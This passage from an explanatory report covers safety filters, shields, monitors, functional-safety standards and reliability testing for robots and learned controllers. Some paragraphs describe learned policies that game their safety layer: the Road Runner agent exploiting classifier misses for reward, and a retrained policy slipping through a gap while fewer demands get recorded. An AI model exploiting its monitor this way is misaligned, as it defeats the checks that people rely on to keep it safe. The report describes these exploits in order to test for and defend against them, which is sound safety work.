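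The proofs still depend on unproven software and assumptions. Bohrer and colleagues list the core programs of two proof assistants (about 12,000 lines), an arithmetic solver and a hand-written program that reads in proofs. They also assume that the untrusted controller can't alter the filter's memory, which matters for a robot whose policy and filter run on the same computer. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the same group later changed the logical foundation to make the method more robust and cover more kinds of model.

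The proof also assumes that the robot's laser detects obstacles. The laser detected about 94% of them, and the proof does not cover the ones it missed. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the same limit for shields. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision, but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises the object ahead. In the shielding software of Pranger and Könighofer, the user also has to write the function that translates the robot's observations into states of the model. A mistake in that function could make the shield look up the wrong state and permit an unsafe action, even if the shield itself is correct.

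Newer tools make it easier to prove the program itself. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote a monitor for robots that work beside people directly in Lean, so that the code that runs is also the code the proofs describe. The monitor reads the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal. It assigns one of four risk levels and picks the mildest response that the level permits:

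| Risk level | Response |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Slow down |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Proofs checked in Lean show that the monitor never lets normal operation continue above the lowest risk level, and that an additional hazard never lowers the risk level. But these proofs don't cover the robot's motion. A monitor that stopped the robot one millimetre from a person could still satisfy both properties, because whoever installs it chooses the distances. Rashid proves more about the program than Cao and colleagues do, but less about the physics. VeriPhy covers both, but for a much simpler machine than a humanoid.

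*Tether* (2026) enforces Lean-verified rules on coding agents. On two benchmarks, counting only runs whose actions it could model, it caught every violation and raised false alarms on 2.3% to 5.0% of harmless runs.

### When no permitted action exists

Many filter proofs assume that the filter can always find a permitted action. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, tested this assumption by simulating a drone with different limits on its acceleration. The drone followed a 22-second path that led into obstacles, and a barrier filter steered it around them.

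| Acceleration limit | Moments with no permitted action | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 352 | −1.415 m |
| 0.75 m/s² | 0 | 0.001 m |
| 1 m/s² | 0 | 0.001 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0 | 0.001 m |

The clearance already subtracts a safety margin of 0.45 m, so a value of −1.415 m means the drone would have overlapped an obstacle by almost a metre. The filter failed at about 16% of the recorded moments.

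The result was hardly better than with no filter, when the smallest clearance was −1.421 m. One likely reason is that when the filter found no permitted action, the program fell back on the original command, reduced to the acceleration limit. That command was still meant to follow the path into the obstacle. A fallback that braked might have done better, but the study didn't test one.

The drone with the weakest acceleration crashed, even though it followed its path more closely than the drones that avoided the obstacles. An engineer who judged the controllers by tracking error alone would have chosen that drone's controller.

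With one obstacle, a designer can check whether a permitted action exists by comparing the acceleration needed with the drone's maximum acceleration away from the obstacle. With several obstacles, the drone may be able to avoid each one separately but not all of them together. Rahmadiansah's theorem therefore assumes that the filter always finds a solution, and the simulations show where that assumption fails. Even the successful runs left a clearance of a millimetre, which a small sensor error would eliminate.

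### Guarantees for learned models and filters

When a layer relies on a model of motion learned from uncertain data, a proof may only be able to limit the probability of a violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn how the system moves using Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty for every prediction. Before each action, the shield estimates the probability that a backup controller could still return the system to a region known to be safe. If that probability is too low, the backup takes over.

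Their theorem adds up the risk allowed at each step. If those risks total ε over a run, the chance of a violation during the run is at most ε. This avoids a weakness of shields that apply a fixed threshold to every decision, where small permitted risks can add up unnoticed. But the allowance per step becomes tiny. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second makes 180,000 in an hour. To keep the hourly risk at 1%, each decision may carry a risk of only

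0.01 / 180,000 ≈ 0.00000006

The proof holds for any policy, including one that is still learning. It requires a backup controller, a region in which that controller is already known to work, and a starting state inside that region. The learned model must also give accurate uncertainty estimates. The shield approximates each prediction as a bell curve, and at such small probabilities a slight error in the curve's tail could matter.

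A learned filter may lack even this kind of guarantee. Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem about perfect filters does not guarantee the safety of their deployed controller, because their filter only approximates the exact correction. Part of the error arises because the network that predicts harm is trained with a discount factor below 1, so it would give distant harm too little weight even if it learned its task perfectly.

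### Testing the hardware

The proofs above also assume that wires, sensors and motor drives work. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such failures. One of its basic tools is safe torque off, a function in the motor drive that blocks the power needed to produce torque, whatever the control software commands. It doesn't brake the motor, so a raised arm could drop unless a mechanical brake holds it.

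Two international standards rate how reliable such a function must be. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL), which run from a to e. For functions that work continuously or often, the levels correspond roughly as follows:

| Dangerous failures per hour | Safety integrity level | Performance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | b or c |
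| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | SIL 2 | d |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | e |

The standards also set requirements for the design process and for how the hardware handles faults. But a high rating doesn't mean the specification is right. A highly reliable thermal cutoff set to trip at 150 °C wouldn't protect a motor that burns out at a lower temperature.

In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose and check that the layer still responds. They might cut a sensor wire, freeze a reading or stop the processor. Some faults are dangerous because they look like normal operation. In a common type of temperature sensor, resistance rises as the temperature falls, so a broken wire looks like extreme cold. A motor cutoff that only checks for high temperatures would never trip with a broken wire. A better cutoff treats an impossibly low reading as a fault and stops the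 motor.

Other faults stay hidden until someone needs the layer, so engineers also test it periodically. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and a full test takes place every T hours, the average chance that the layer is broken when needed is about

λT/2

If a reflex layer develops an average of one hidden fault per million hours, testing it yearly leaves about a 0.4% chance that it will be faulty when needed. Testing it monthly reduces that chance to about 0.04%. Both figures assume that the test finds every fault and that someone repairs it straight away.

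ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its current edition, published in 2025, states functional-safety requirements more explicitly than the 2011 edition. The standard suits machines that become safe when they stop moving, but a humanoid that loses torque falls, possibly onto a person. ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, was still a draft in 2025.

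A humanoid could kneel or sit down before its power goes off, but its balance controller would have to keep working during the emergency stop. If that controller is a learned policy, the safety layer depends on the component it is supposed to override. A separate, simpler controller for sitting down would avoid this, but engineers would have to show that it works from any posture the policy might leave the robot in.

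### How many hours, and how many demands?

Operating experience can support a claim about reliability, but low failure rates take a long time to demonstrate. Suppose a layer fails once per million hours on average. The chance of seeing no failure in T hours is then

e^(−T / 1,000,000)

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than this, a company needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

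T = 1,000,000 · ln 20 ≈ 3 million hours

Running day and night, one robot would need about 342 years to complete the required 3 million or so hours without a failure, while a thousand robots would need about 125 days. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The calculation also assumes that the robots are alike, that their conditions match future use, and that nothing important changes during testing.

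The hours alone don't show how often the layer had to act. An occasion on which the layer has to act is called a demand. If the layer misses 1 demand in 1,000, and each miss is independent of the others, the rate of misses depends on the policy:

| Demands | Misses per hour | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 hours | 0.00001 | 100,000 hours, or about 11 years |
| Ten per hour | 0.01 | 100 hours, or about 4 days |

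The layer is identical in both rows, so a policy that often proposes actions its filter must correct can cancel out the benefit of a reliable layer. In the drone maze, the filter corrected about two fifths of the proposed actions. At 50 actions a second, that share would mean 72,000 corrections an hour.

Multiplying that number by 1 in 1,000 gives 72, but this is not a reliable estimate of the number of accidents. It can be too high because corrections within a second of each other concern almost the same situation, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and because not every missed correction does harm. It can also be too low if learning makes misses more common, as happened in Road Runner, where the classifier's misses earned reward.

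Under IEC 61508, engineers rate a safety function differently depending on how often it has to act. They rate the chance of failure per demand if it has to act no more than once a year, and failures per hour if it has to act more often. A thermal cutoff on a robot that rarely overheats might belong to the first group, but it might move to the second after a software update that makes the robot run hot.

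### Run-time assurance in aircraft

The aviation standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, describes how to put an unverified controller behind a trusted layer. A monitor watches the aircraft, and a switch hands control to a recovery function. Developers verify these three parts to the level that the hazard requires. They can then hold the complex controller to a lower standard, because the aircraft's safety doesn't depend on it alone.

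The F-16's automatic ground-collision system has the best-known record of any reflex layer. It entered service in 2014, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, which is strong evidence that a recovery layer can work outside a laboratory. But human pilots rarely fly towards the ground by accident, so the system seldom has to intervene. Its record doesn't show how it would perform beneath a policy that had learned to rely on it.

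Learned policies have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed fighter. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported in 2024 that the programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, and that safety pilots on board never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

The 21 flights are a notable achievement but a small sample. Even if none had involved an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so they didn't all test the same version.

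### What retraining does to a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies often retrain the learned policies they deploy, and each kind of evidence then has to meet a different test.

| Evidence | What it assumes about the policy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a filter handles any proposal | Only that the robot's motion still fits the model | Stays valid if the model still fits |
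| Proof for one control rule | Exactly that rule | Needs a new proof |
| Failure-free hours | The same behaviour | The count starts again |
| Miss rate per demand | The same kinds of demand | Needs new tests |
| Hardware failure rate | Similar heat, vibration and number of stops | Needs a check |

A proof that covers any action the policy proposes is the most durable evidence, but it can still depend on the policy indirectly. If a new policy moves the robot faster or makes it chatter, the dynamics model's error may exceed the bound the proof assumes.

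The hardware can also age faster, because a relay wears each time it switches. A policy that triggers ten stops an hour wears the relay a thousand times as fast as one that triggers a stop every 100 hours.

A company can limit the work by writing the assumptions into the safety case as numbers, such as a maximum demand rate and a maximum model error. The robot can then record both during operation. If a retrained policy exceeds either figure, the old evidence no longer applies, and the company learns this before an accident. A plant check like ModelPlex's already covers model error by comparing the robot's actual motion with the model at every step. But staying below both figures doesn't show that the old evidence still applies, because a policy that exploits a gap in the layer may cause fewer recorded demands than before.

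### Searching for failures

Random tests rarely find a failure that needs an unusual series of actions. Suppose a filter fails only if the policy accelerates ten times in a row, and a random test chooses each time between accelerating, coasting and braking. The chance of hitting the right series is

(1/3)¹⁰ = 1 in 59,049

An optimiser can do much better if it receives a score showing how close each test came to failure. For the cart, that score could be the smallest spare distance, d − v²/(2b), during the run. The optimiser tries all three actions at each of the ten steps and keeps the one that leaves the least spare distance. If every acceleration brings the cart closer to failure, the optimiser finds the series of actions that causes the failure in 30 runs.

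The score also helps when only one moment matters. With λ = 20, the barrier filter would let the example cart accelerate out of its safe set, reducing the spare distance from 0.2 m to −0.22 m in a single step. A search over starting distances and speeds would detect the negative score long before the simulated cart hit the wall.

Cao and colleagues use a similar search before attempting a proof. Their program tests each formula on sample states and rejects it if any state violates an obligation. Passing doesn't prove a formula correct, because the samples can't cover every state. An SMT solver can then search all the states at once, but only if the formulas are simple enough.

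For more complicated systems, a learning algorithm can search for failures. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning algorithm controls disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other aircraft, and receives a reward for causing a failure. The reward is larger when the disturbances are more likely, which steers the algorithm away from far-fetched accidents. Researchers developed the method to test ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

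A reflex layer also needs the kind of test that Zhang and colleagues ran on their frozen filter, in which new policies train against the layer and are rewarded for crossing its limits. These policies need as much training as the layer would face in use. The Road Runner agent played about 16 million frames before its exploit appeared, so a test that ended after one million would have missed the flaw in the classifier.

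This kind of search can't estimate how often failures will occur, because it deliberately produces conditions that are rare in normal use. Failure-free hours can support an estimate of the failure rate under present conditions, but they may not reveal a gap that the next policy will exploit. After each retraining, a company would need to repeat the search and restart the count of failure-free hours. It should also start the new search from different random conditions, because a repair that blocks the exploit already found may leave a similar one open.
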